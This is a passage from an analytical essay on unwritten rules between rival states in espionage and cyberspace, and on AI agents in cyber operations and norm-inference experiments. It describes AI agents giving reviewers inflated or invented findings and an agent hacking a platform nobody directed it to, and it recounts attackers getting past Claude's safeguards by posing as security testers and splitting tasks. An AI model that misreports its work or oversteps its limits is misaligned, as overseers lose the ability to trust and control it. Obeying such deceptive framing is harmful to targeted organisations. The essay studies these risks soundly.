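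Fear of retaliation against their own officers explains the two services' restraint better than fear of nuclear war does. Both had the means and plenty of opportunities to kill the other's officers, and killing a CIA officer in Vienna would hardly have started a nuclear war. Participants also described this limit on killing in their own accounts, so historians did not invent it.

Of the unwritten rules compared here, the rule that each power stays out of the other's sphere of influence has the weakest support. Washington would probably have stayed out of Hungary whatever Moscow did in Latin America, because the risk of war was reason enough. Moscow did not stay out of Cuba. Neither government ever appealed to the supposed rule, and the evidence for it is largely a pattern that outside observers noticed.

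## Do rival states share unwritten rules in cyberspace?

Most hacking by states is espionage, so the limits that spies kept in the Cold War are a natural place to look for limits in cyberspace. The comparison is imperfect because a KGB officer who photographed papers in an American office could rarely also black out the city, while a hacker who controls a network can sometimes use the same access to steal data and to wreck the network. Scholars and practitioners disagree about whether states share any limits on using such access, and where those limits would come from.

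### Learning by contact

Fischerkeller and the political scientist Richard Harknett argue that states learn the limits by operating against each other. Networks connect rivals constantly, so each runs repeated campaigns, hoping that small gains will add up to a shift in power. The main limit of this agreed competition is that no state mounts a cyber operation equivalent to an armed attack. When Fischerkeller wrote in 2018, much was still unsettled below that threshold, and he feared that a state could escalate by accident.

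Fischerkeller divides Schelling's idea of a focal point into two parts. He uses "focal point" for the feature that rivals' attention settles on, and "boundary condition" for the range of conduct they accept towards it. If the focal point were electricity grids, for instance, the boundary condition might be that a state may map a rival's grid but not switch it off. He adds that agreed competition lasts only while no state falls so far behind that armed conflict looks like the better option. A state that keeps winning therefore has a reason to ease off.

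American policy partly follows this theory. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", which means contesting rivals continuously, often outside American networks. Fischerkeller thought this could work as tacit bargaining, but only if Washington said more clearly what limits it wanted.

States' past behaviour is consistent with the main limit. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 after blaming it for cyberattacks that crippled Albanian government services, but NATO did not invoke its mutual-defence clause. No major power has publicly treated a cyber operation by another as an armed attack. This record is weaker evidence of how states arrived at the limit, because fear of war alone would have produced the same restraint without any learning.

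### Rules inherited from spies

Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, asked six authors whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest, and the answers split almost evenly. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argued that it largely is. Rival intelligence services try to steal information, protect their own and corrupt the other side's. They also spread propaganda and sabotage each other's organisations, as they did long before computers. He thinks cyber operations differ from this older work only in degree.

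If Rovner is right, states may not need to negotiate new norms, because spies settled the rules through practice, perhaps before cyberspace existed. Michael Warner, a historian at Cyber Command, objected that operations on this scale are no longer just intelligence work, and Fischerkeller and Harknett agreed. The editors added that an operation may become harder to keep secret as it grows. Secrecy matters for any inherited rule because much of the restraint over Korea and the U-2 depended on both governments being able to stay silent.

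Georgieva (2020), in *The unexpected norm-setters*, argues that intelligence agencies set norms through their actions, regardless of what their foreign ministries say. Her evidence comes from hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers stole from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and published. One set, known as Territorial Dispute, checked whether other states' hackers were already inside a computer that the NSA had entered. It scanned for traces of 45 kinds of malware, 23 of which researchers in Budapest identified. Some belonged to Russian, Chinese and North Korean operations that the NSA had been tracking long before the public heard of them.

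The tools came with instructions telling the operator to learn more about the other intruder, ask a supervisor or pull out at once, depending on what he found. Georgieva infers that the agencies take each other's presence for granted, avoid confrontation and expect the same in return. If there were no norm, she argues, the NSA would have had no reason to be so careful. But even without a norm, it would have had an obvious reason to be careful, which was to avoid exposing its own operation. The leak shows that the NSA treated foreign spies on a network as routine, but evidence from one agency cannot show that the others had the same understanding.

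### Norms or costs?

Uren (2025), in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, doubts that the people who design cyber operations care about norms. He thinks governments care about political consequences and the risk of retaliation. He was responding to a study by the German think tank Interface. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) similarly says that operators seldom try to comply fully with norms, but do weigh the consequences they might face for breaking them.

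Unwritten rules also rest partly on fear, so the two views differ mainly over where states will stop. If only fear of the consequences restrains states, they will go as far as each victim's weakness allows, and that limit will shift with the balance of power. If they share a rule, their conduct should change at a line both sides recognise, and victims should react differently when it is crossed.

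### Stealing secrets for the state and for companies

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The files included details of finances, drug use and foreign contacts, which could help a foreign intelligence service recruit agents or identify American ones. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. He said one had to salute the Chinese for what they had done, and that American agencies would not have hesitated given the same chance. The Obama administration imposed no public sanctions for the theft.

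A year earlier, Washington had reacted very differently to Chinese hacking of American companies. ChinaFile's *Is This the Best Response to China's Cyber-Attacks?* (2014) describes the unprecedented criminal charges that the United States brought against Chinese military officials for spying on firms such as U.S. Steel and Westinghouse. Beijing called the claims "concocted" and cancelled the activities of a joint working group on the internet. Although the thefts from companies were far smaller than the loss of the personnel records, Washington objected to their purpose. It accepted spying for national security but not spying to help a state's own businesses.

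China had not accepted that distinction. In AFP's *With hacking case, US hopes fade that China can play by 'rules'* (2014), Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations summarised China's position: it had not written these rules and did not necessarily agree with them. In September 2015 Xi made the pledge against commercial theft described earlier. The security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups fell from about sixty a month at the 2013 peak to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge explains little of it. The criminal charges and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military may have contributed.

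The improvement did not last. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and the attempt to create an international norm against commercial espionage is dead, according to an article in Lawfare, a national security law site. China has not renewed its pledge, and the G20 group of large economies has not renewed a similar one it made in 2015.

The United States is now reconsidering its own limit. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that Chinese companies in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets. His statement did not in itself break the American rule, which restricts what spies may do with a company's secrets rather than which companies they may target. In *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce nevertheless accused Washington of ignoring limits it had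 set itself in a 2014 directive and a 2022 executive order. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to prove its relevance* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, stressed how unusually blunt the remarks were. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), the ministry said that they had "ripped off the fig leaf" covering secret theft. Beijing can hardly have been surprised that the United States spied on Chinese companies, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that the NSA had penetrated the networks of the Chinese firm Huawei. Carson's distinction between knowing and acknowledging would suggest that the new offence was the admission.

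A month later David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, went further in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), which calls on Washington to lift its ban on spying for commercial advantage. He says the ban used to make sense partly because the United States led in so many technologies that it had more to lose than to gain from making such spying legitimate, but he thinks that reason no longer holds. Guancha's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026) reports that he would confine the spying to a few adversaries and share the results only with designated advanced industries. The Trump administration had not revoked the ban by late October.

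Cohen's argument supports the sceptics, since it treats the limit as a policy to drop once it stops being useful. The American distinction would also be hard for an AI agent to apply. It allows the theft of a chip design if analysts use the design to assess a rival's weapons, but not if an official passes it to a manufacturer. An agent that copies the file may have no way of knowing which will happen.

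The tolerance for spying on governments has lasted much longer. In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other agencies found intruders in a system they use to analyse public information, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The hackers had probably used an AI tool called Artex, and the breach exposed no classified material. An FBI crime database had also been breached. Jay Clayton, who now holds Clapper's old post, said such incidents had long been part of American life and that the FBI was handling its breach "in the ordinary course".

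By early December officials were more confident that hackers linked to China were behind these breaches, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). No agency had publicly confirmed China's involvement. China's embassy objected to what it called disinformation and urged countries to write new rules on AI and cybersecurity together. President Trump had told an interviewer, "We spy on China; they spy on us," shortly before he met Xi that November.

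Clapper and Clayton reacted similarly, eleven years apart and under very different presidents, which favours Rovner's view that the rules of espionage carried over to cyberspace. The 2026 case is weaker evidence than the 2015 one because Washington had not formally blamed anyone and may have had diplomatic reasons to play the matter down. Any covert retaliation would also be missing from the public record.

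### The careful intruder and the careless one

Two campaigns, both mainly espionage, came to light within three months of each other and can be used to compare how states react to recklessness. In the first, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in a software update from SolarWinds, an American company whose products manage computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The hackers then broke into only around a hundred companies and nine federal agencies, and appear to have disabled the back door on most of the networks that did not interest them.

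In early 2021, hackers working for China exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a common email server. As the flaws became known, the hackers broke into tens of thousands of servers, far more than they could have wanted to read. They left behind web shells, small programs that let an outsider control the server. Other groups then used the same openings, and the FBI got a court's permission to delete web shells from hundreds of American machines. Interface cites the hacking campaign as a deliberate loss of control.

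Russia received a heavier penalty than China, although a rule against recklessness would have called for the reverse. In April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten of its officials, and Moscow expelled ten Americans. That July the United States and its allies publicly condemned the Exchange campaign, which Britain called reckless, but they imposed no sanctions for it. Washington treated the two countries differently partly because it was also punishing Russia for election interference, and partly because sanctions on China would have hurt the United States more. Even so, a person or machine that learned the limits only from the penalties would conclude that careful spying is worse than careless spying. The public condemnations are a better guide to what governments object to, though they are easy to issue.

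Another reason the White House gave for punishing Russia was that the SolarWinds back door could have let Moscow disrupt thousands of systems as well as spy on them.

### Why spying and preparing to attack look alike

Thieves and saboteurs both have to get into a network, obtain the passwords of users with more access, map the systems and leave a hidden way back. They differ only at the end, when a thief copies the files and a saboteur sends a command to wipe them or to open a circuit breaker. Until then, a defender sees the same traces. An intruder's orders may also change while he is inside, and Interface accepts that it is often impossible to tell whether disruption is the goal.

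The defender still has some clues to an intruder's purpose. A water company holds few secrets that a foreign government would want, so an intruder who spends years there probably has a purpose other than stealing them. The intruder's tools can also hint at that purpose. Interface points to malware built for industrial machinery, designs that make it easy to add a data-wiping function, and control systems that can activate many implants at once.

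American officials used this kind of reasoning to separate two Chinese groups. Salt Typhoon broke into telephone companies, and its access threatened the systems the FBI uses for wiretaps, according to IANS. Telephone networks are a classic target for spies, and officials mostly described the campaign as espionage. Volt Typhoon entered energy, water, transport and communications companies, and in some cases stayed for at least five years. American agencies and their allies warned in February 2024 that the group's choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage and that it was positioning itself to disrupt those targets. Volt Typhoon mostly used administrative tools already installed on its victims' machines. This left investigators little malware to examine, so they had to rely heavily on the choice of targets.

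That choice is suggestive, but it doesn't answer the question for every network. Someone who controls a telephone company's equipment can listen to calls or cut them off. Rovner also considers it normal intelligence work to place assets in peacetime that will collect information during a war.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that American and Chinese officials had discussed Volt Typhoon at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Chinese officials reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. If the Americans were right, China was sending the kind of signal Schelling described, but it was making a threat without offering to observe any limit in return. The hackers had also worked hard to stay hidden, which fits an intrusion meant as a weapon much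 better than one meant as a message.

China is not the only state that does this. Interface's examples include malware in Russia's power grid, meant for use if Moscow interfered in elections, and The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had been placing code there. The major powers may therefore be following a narrower rule that allows them to prepare to disrupt each other's infrastructure but not to disrupt it in peacetime. The record is consistent with such a rule, but deterrence alone would produce the same record, and no public evidence shows that the governments regard their restraint as a shared understanding.

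### What the written norms leave out

In 2015, a United Nations expert group set out eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. After stalled talks resumed, member states reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and in July 2025 they agreed to create a permanent forum to continue the discussion. None of the norms forbids espionage. Under one, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that, contrary to their obligations under international law, "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use. Dormant access does neither, so a state can claim to respect this norm while placing code in a rival's power grid for later use.

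Interface points out that states have also never agreed on what critical infrastructure is, and some keep their lists secret. German law covers only some hospitals, so a literal reader could conclude that disabling a small one is acceptable, even though patients might die. More guidance does not necessarily help, since a US Air Force planner has roughly 300 pages of doctrine to consult.

Interface therefore proposes seven "red flags", any of which should bring a firm response:

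- causing injury or death, even indirectly and without intending to
- inflicting psychological harm on a large part of the population
- intervening in domestic politics, for example by tampering with an election
- causing physical destruction or major physical disruption
- pre-positioning for the disruption of civilian infrastructure
- preparing a battlefield by interfering with military systems such as air defences
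- lacking or losing control of an operation, including its tools and contractors

The list draws on 34 interviews, a survey with 29 responses and a workshop. Its working group paid particular attention to Chinese campaigns, so the flags are better evidence of what China's critics object to than of what both sides accept. Some flags also match state practice poorly. Interface counts the theft of 1.5 million people's health records as psychological harm, but Clapper treated the theft of far more personnel files as good espionage.

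Uren thinks a list from a German think tank will not change what states do. He agrees that they have avoided killing people through cyber operations, and Interface found no public case directly linked to a death or injury. But he says election interference is fairly common and has never drawn a response painful enough to stop it. During the 2016 American election, some Americans benefited from the interference and did not want to admit it had happened. He thinks most destructive attacks are by strong states against weaker ones. He says states mostly avoid pre-positioning but will do it when they can get away with it. The United States has objected to Volt Typhoon, but disputes over tariffs, minerals and technology have overshadowed the complaint.

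Uren is more hopeful about loss of control. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage, including to Russian firms. Nothing comparable has happened since, and he thinks governments may have learned from it. Avoiding a repeat is also in their own interest, because no government wants an excited contractor to start a crisis. But like Interface, he worries that operators may now use AI-written code they do not understand.

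Interface and Uren disagree less than they seem to. Interface expects its flags to bind states only if victims respond consistently to breaches, and Uren complains that they do not. The responses to SolarWinds and Exchange support him. A published list of flags could still help a government explain what it is punishing, which neither response made clear.

### Which limits hold

These ratings describe conduct outside open war, as far as the public record shows it.

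| Limit | Standing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do not kill or injure people through a cyber operation | Widely kept | Interface found no public case directly linked to this |
| Do not wreck or black out a major power's infrastructure | Widely kept | Rivals have placed code for this purpose but have not used it |
| Do not treat spying on governments as an act of war | Widely kept | Mild reactions in 2015 and 2026, and sanctions and expulsions at most over SolarWinds |
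| Do not let an operation spread out of control | Disputed | No repeat of NotPetya, but the Exchange campaign drew only condemnation |
| Do not pre-position code in civilian infrastructure | Disputed | Washington objects to Volt Typhoon but has reportedly done the same in Russia |
| Do not damage a weaker state's infrastructure | Broken | The Stuxnet worm in Iran and blackouts in Ukraine |
| Do not steal trade secrets to help your own companies | Broken | Theft continued after the 2015 pledge, though the American ban still stood in October 2026 |
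| Do not interfere in another state's elections | Broken | Operations against Ukrainian, American and French elections |

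## What do AI agents already decide in cyber operations?

An AI agent can keep or break an unwritten rule only where it has a choice. The NotPetya malware had almost none, because it spread wherever its code allowed. An agent picks its next step based on what it has found so far, so it makes some choices that a hacker or his commander used to make. Most public evidence about which choices agents now make comes from companies that caught intruders, so it omits undetected operations and includes little about American and allied services.

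### A spying campaign run mostly by Claude

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic found that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

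Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. People chose which organisations to attack and then stepped in at a few points. They gave approval before Claude exploited the weaknesses it had found, and again before it used stolen passwords to move deeper into a network. They also made the final decision on which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

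The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures effort, so it is a poor guide to who controlled the campaign. The small share of work left to people included most of the decisions that a rival government would care about. But the people reviewing Claude's work relied on its reports, which often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries. Anthropic treats these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the hackers had to check everything. Such errors could also lead a state to breach a tacit limit by accident. For example, an officer might approve entry to what the agent has described as an office network when the network actually controls a power station.

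Claude also had little chance of recognising that any rule between states applied, because the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the campaign into small tasks that each looked innocent.

### The first fully automated attack

In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google's researchers called exploit_agent. It watches for security fixes to widely used software, infers the flaw behind each fix, then writes and launches an attack. People built the system, connected it to several AI models and wrote its settings, but nobody had to approve an attack before it went ahead.

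There is no good evidence that a state was behind it. Google did not name a group or a government. The code comments were in Russian, and data from the victims pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, but criminals could have left the same evidence.

The attackers were also careless, and Google's evidence came from a server they had left exposed. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes Google's view that such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects them to become stealthier. Until they do, they may strain states' tolerance for espionage, since a government can more easily overlook an intrusion that few people have noticed.

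The server also held a script for deleting other attackers' web shells. The instructions that came with the leaked NSA tools left it to a person to decide what to do about another state's hackers. A script that removes every competitor it finds skips that decision, even if the competitor is a foreign intelligence service that would see the removal as a hostile act.

### State hackers in late 2026

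Evidence of state involvement is much stronger for Artex, the tool that hackers probably used in the CIA breach. Artex coordinates a team of AI agents and was built to test network defences. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). A person chooses the target and the goal, then one agent plans each move and others carry it out.

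In October the security firm CrowdStrike found a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda using the AI-powered Artex against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries within 11 days, according to *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and nuclear organisations. At nine organisations, there was evidence that the hackers kept working after breaking in, according to *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026).

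A human operator gave the agents orders, which are labelled "human instruction" in Chinese in transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes orders to obtain administrators' passwords and to look for machines without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. The agents chose most of the steps between these orders. They issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, whereas a hacker at a keyboard had managed about 40 at most. That is more than one command every 2.4 seconds, so the operator can't have considered each one.

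A second Chinese state-sponsored group, Storm-0940, used Artex against hundreds of organisations in the same period, according to *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026). Google also found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own framework, probably for espionage.

All of these state operations look like spying, which rivals mostly tolerate. But in the most disruptive attacks of that autumn, hackers tampered with refrigeration at dozens of European grocery shops in one night, spoiling food. The attacks also affected French blood banks. Some experts suspected Russia and others Iran, but Sabin found no clear evidence linking the attacks to AI. The reporting so far shows agents making choices within espionage operations, but includes no confirmed case of an agent choosing to disrupt a rival's services for a state.

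### What governments plan to hand over

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) promises to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", as quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Unlike defence, which can stay inside American networks, disruption usually means acting in someone else's. The strategy also promises to deploy the "full suite" of the government's defensive and offensive cyber operations.

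The White House (2026) said when it announced the strategy that it was also meant for adversaries, which makes it a signal, but it is vague about agents. The passage on AI, which Cyber Daily quotes, adds that American diplomacy will ensure that agents advance "global stability", but it does not mention which decisions people will keep. A rival can learn from it that the United States will use agents, but not what limits those agents would observe. Fischerkeller had the same worry about persistent engagement in 2018.

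The same month, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a study of where this could lead. Ee, Rosen and colleagues use the term in the title, shortened to HACCAs, for systems that could run a whole campaign without meaningful human direction, at the level of the best criminal groups or of state hackers. The Just Security article, which is based on the study, counts a system as a HACCA only if it could carry out an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars, such as the 2015 theft of the American personnel files. The article suggests that such systems could be feasible before the end of the decade.

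No publicly known operation meets that definition. Vapor Panda's campaign was large enough, but a person directed it. The system Google found needed no direction, but it attacked ordinary websites. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion, though it struggled against a network with active defenders. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, so later ones may well do better.

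According to the Just Security article, HACCAs probably won't make states less cautious about escalation, although these agents would allow more frequent and more damaging attacks on military systems. The article notes that decades of cyber operations between rivals have rarely caused serious escalation, partly because states calibrated them carefully and human operators could pause, redirect or abort them.

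This is a plausible forecast of what governments will want, because a war does the same harm whether a person or a machine provoked it. But past restraint depended partly on a person being able to stop the operation, and a HACCA would by definition run with little human direction. A cautious government could therefore deploy an agent that crosses a limit the government meant to keep. The article also warns of this. Its main example is an operation that causes a crisis before anyone can explain, because it spreads too far or a rival mistakes it for an attack on its nuclear command systems. Agents have already entered systems nobody directed them to. Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked the development platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets.

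### One operation, stage by stage

Suppose a state sends an AI agent to read the correspondence of a rival's energy ministry. Most of the detail about what the agent would decide and what its operators would decide comes from the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, so another intelligence service might divide the work differently.

**Choosing targets.** Spies commonly break into ministries, but an intruder in a power company may look like a saboteur. People chose which organisations to attack in the 2025 campaign, and Artex also depends on an operator to name the target organisation. The agent then decides which machines inside it to pursue. Claude mapped its victims' networks and identified the valuable systems by itself. In the energy ministry, the machine that looks most valuable could be one that connects to the electricity grid's control room. A limit on touching infrastructure would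 apply to that machine, even though the ministry itself is a normal target for spies.

**Spreading.** The ministry's network probably also connects to suppliers and other governments, and the agent has to choose which connections to follow. In 2025 the operators reviewed the stolen passwords and authorised access to especially sensitive systems, while Claude worked out what each password opened. Anthropic does not explain how systems were classed as sensitive. If the agent makes that judgement, it also controls which questions reach a person. The choice of connections matters more when the victim is a software company, as several of Storm-0940's were, because a supplier's access can lead to all of its customers. The Russian hackers behind SolarWinds had such access and seem to have given up most of what they did not need. An agent would have to make the same choice, or somebody would have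 to order it in advance.

**Staying.** An intruder who wants to return leaves a hidden way back in, which can be used for spying or pre-positioning. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude created a back-door account before a person reviewed its work. The hackers later appear to have passed their access to other teams for longer operations, so the agent set up the way back in and people decided how to use it. Agents may come to make more of these decisions themselves. The Just Security article describes small AI models that attackers could install on a victim's machine to make tactical decisions there without outside guidance, and notes that Google has already seen early versions.

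Claude had the most freedom when collecting data. It searched databases, picked out a technology company's proprietary information and sorted what it found by intelligence value. A person then approved what the group would finally take, but chose from what Claude had collected. Taking diplomatic letters from the energy ministry would be ordinary espionage, but taking a turbine manufacturer's designs might break the American rule on trade secrets, depending on who later received them.

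**Leaving.** A departing intruder can close the openings it made or leave them for anyone to use, as the hackers in the Exchange campaign did. Little is known about who makes that decision today. Anthropic's account of the campaign that used Claude ends with Claude writing up its work for a handover, and describes no cleanup stage. The hackers also didn't decide when Claude's part would end, because Anthropic banned their accounts as it identified them. A state that runs its agents on a foreign company's model could lose them halfway through an operation, with back doors still open in the target ministry's network. If the ministry found them, it could easily conclude that the intruder had meant to stay.

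## Can an AI agent infer a rule that nobody has stated?

An AI agent inside a rival's energy ministry can respect a limit on touching the electricity grid only if it knows the limit exists. If its training text describes the limit, the agent only has to recall it. Otherwise it has to infer the limit from what states do and how others react. Models recall familiar norms very well, but experiments published in late 2026 suggest they are much worse at learning new ones by observation.

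### Familiar norms and silly rules

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well models recall everyday American norms. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans rated how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, and the models predicted the average rating for each. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 people, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8 per cent of them. The comparison slightly favoured the models, because the researchers asked them to predict the average but asked people only for their own judgement. The models also made some large errors, often in the same direction as one another. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted an average of 2.7 for reading in church, but people's average rating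 was 6.4.

To test whether a model can infer a norm, researchers need one it can't have read about, so they invent "silly rules". The term comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which defines a rule as silly if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit. The paper's example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke, though on nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned to make arrows by watching them might drop the smoke and dark feathers as useless. But the Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and their mockery is better evidence of a rule than the habit itself.

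Silly rules can still help a group. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they gave members more chances to see whether others still punished breaches. Groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow were more likely to survive when members wrongly doubted that others would punish breaches, and they broke up faster when enforcement had really collapsed. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The gun that the British fired at seven every evening on the Western Front may have worked similarly, since each harmless shot showed that the understanding still held.

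Silly rules are useful for testing because an agent can't work them out from common sense or recall them from memory. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute breaks normative competence into detecting sanctions, attributing them to specific behaviours and adjusting future actions. An agent has to do all three to learn a silly rule.

### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts models into small simulated communities, each with one hidden norm. The model controls a newcomer on a grid laid out as a café or another public place, alongside several scripted agents. The newcomer has an errand with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of the 50 possible norms bars everybody from the bottom door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and others set the shape of a queue or assign seats by shirt colour. Any agent can break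 the norm, but a red cross then marks that agent for one turn. The newcomer loses 20 points for each breach and gains 10 for each goal.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, the model chooses a move and writes its best guess at the norm. At least one of the scripted agents ignores the norm, so there are usually breaches to observe. The researchers then freeze the model's last guess and test the newcomer in new episodes, half in the same café and half somewhere else. They arrange each test so the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means completing both goals without a breach.

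| Who controlled the newcomer | Joint success, same place | Joint success, new place | Goals completed, same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human run for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when it was given the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm rather than being unable to follow it. Stating the rule is therefore an obvious remedy wherever somebody can do so. The human score shows only that people can solve the task. Fifty people tried a sample of 25 norms, and the researchers kept the best run for each, so an average person may do no better than Claude. Four small open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent, which suggests that the ability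 improves as models get stronger, and newer models may well do better.

The models learned quickly for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped, although they kept breaking norms and being penalised. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this idea from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. NormGym marks every breach with a red cross, so one of those moves should have refuted the idea. The model dropped it only after being penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

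Part of this gap may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. The prompt described the model's own penalties in words, and the model's memory recorded them. Other agents' penalties appeared only as crosses in the current image, and the memory did not record them. An agent operating in a foreign network could face a similar imbalance, because it would have complete logs of its own activity but only scattered reports of everyone else's.

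Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill in a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. The best training method combined choosing permitted moves with judging whether other agents' moves were violations. It raised joint success from 0 to 13.7 per cent. The model became much better at the exercises but barely revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

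Penalties alone did not teach the norm to a simpler kind of agent, which learned by trial and error over a million steps. Without penalties, it completed every errand in the familiar café but usually broke the norm. With them, it learned mainly to do nothing, completing only about a tenth of its goals and standing still more than half the time.

### Reading the Room

In NormGym, the model is told in its prompt that a norm exists and asked to find it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with NormGym's, studies a newcomer that gets no such hint. The newcomer discusses hard multiple-choice questions with two other AI agents, who know a silly rule about writing, such as including a star symbol or replacing the word "and" with "drendal". They share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message follows the rule, and otherwise reply "No response."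 The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can see their reasoning, so it has a reason to learn the rule. Over 50 questions, it mostly watches at first and gradually takes part more often.

A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the rules, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model than their usual one. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. It had transcripts of correct behaviour and a record of its own rejections, but no instruction to look for a rule in them.

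The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a separate step that edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They built four versions:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the style of past transcripts.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the rule seems to be and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that the others accepted with messages that they refused.
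- Theory of Mind keeps a running estimate of what each of the other agents believes the rule to be.

All four modules helped, but Direct Edit did best, and its messages followed the rule 61 per cent of the time on average. The model inside the module also made a large difference. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 69 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 35 per cent. Some of the failures probably had little to do with inference. Modules followed rules that called for a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61 per cent of the time, but rules that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. A model can infer that it must use a word exactly twice and still miscount. NormGym separates inferring a rule from carrying it out by giving one model the norm, whereas the debate scores combine the two.

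The more serious failure appeared when the researchers gave the other agents personal habits unrelated to the rule. The newcomer copied these too, and the combinations of module and model that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this rule, but its instructions to the newcomer also included the habits of using a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

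Copying remained common even when it used up limited space. The researchers capped messages at 200 words and introduced wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly all the modules, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Young children also copy pointless actions, but the psychological research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that they copy less when doing so has a drawback.

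An agent that mistakes a habit for a rule could misjudge a rival. Suppose a foreign intelligence service always leaves a network at weekends because its staff go home. An agent that took this for a rule would needlessly stop its own operations at weekends, and it might also treat another service's Saturday intrusion as a provocation.

### Why the NormGym test looks better

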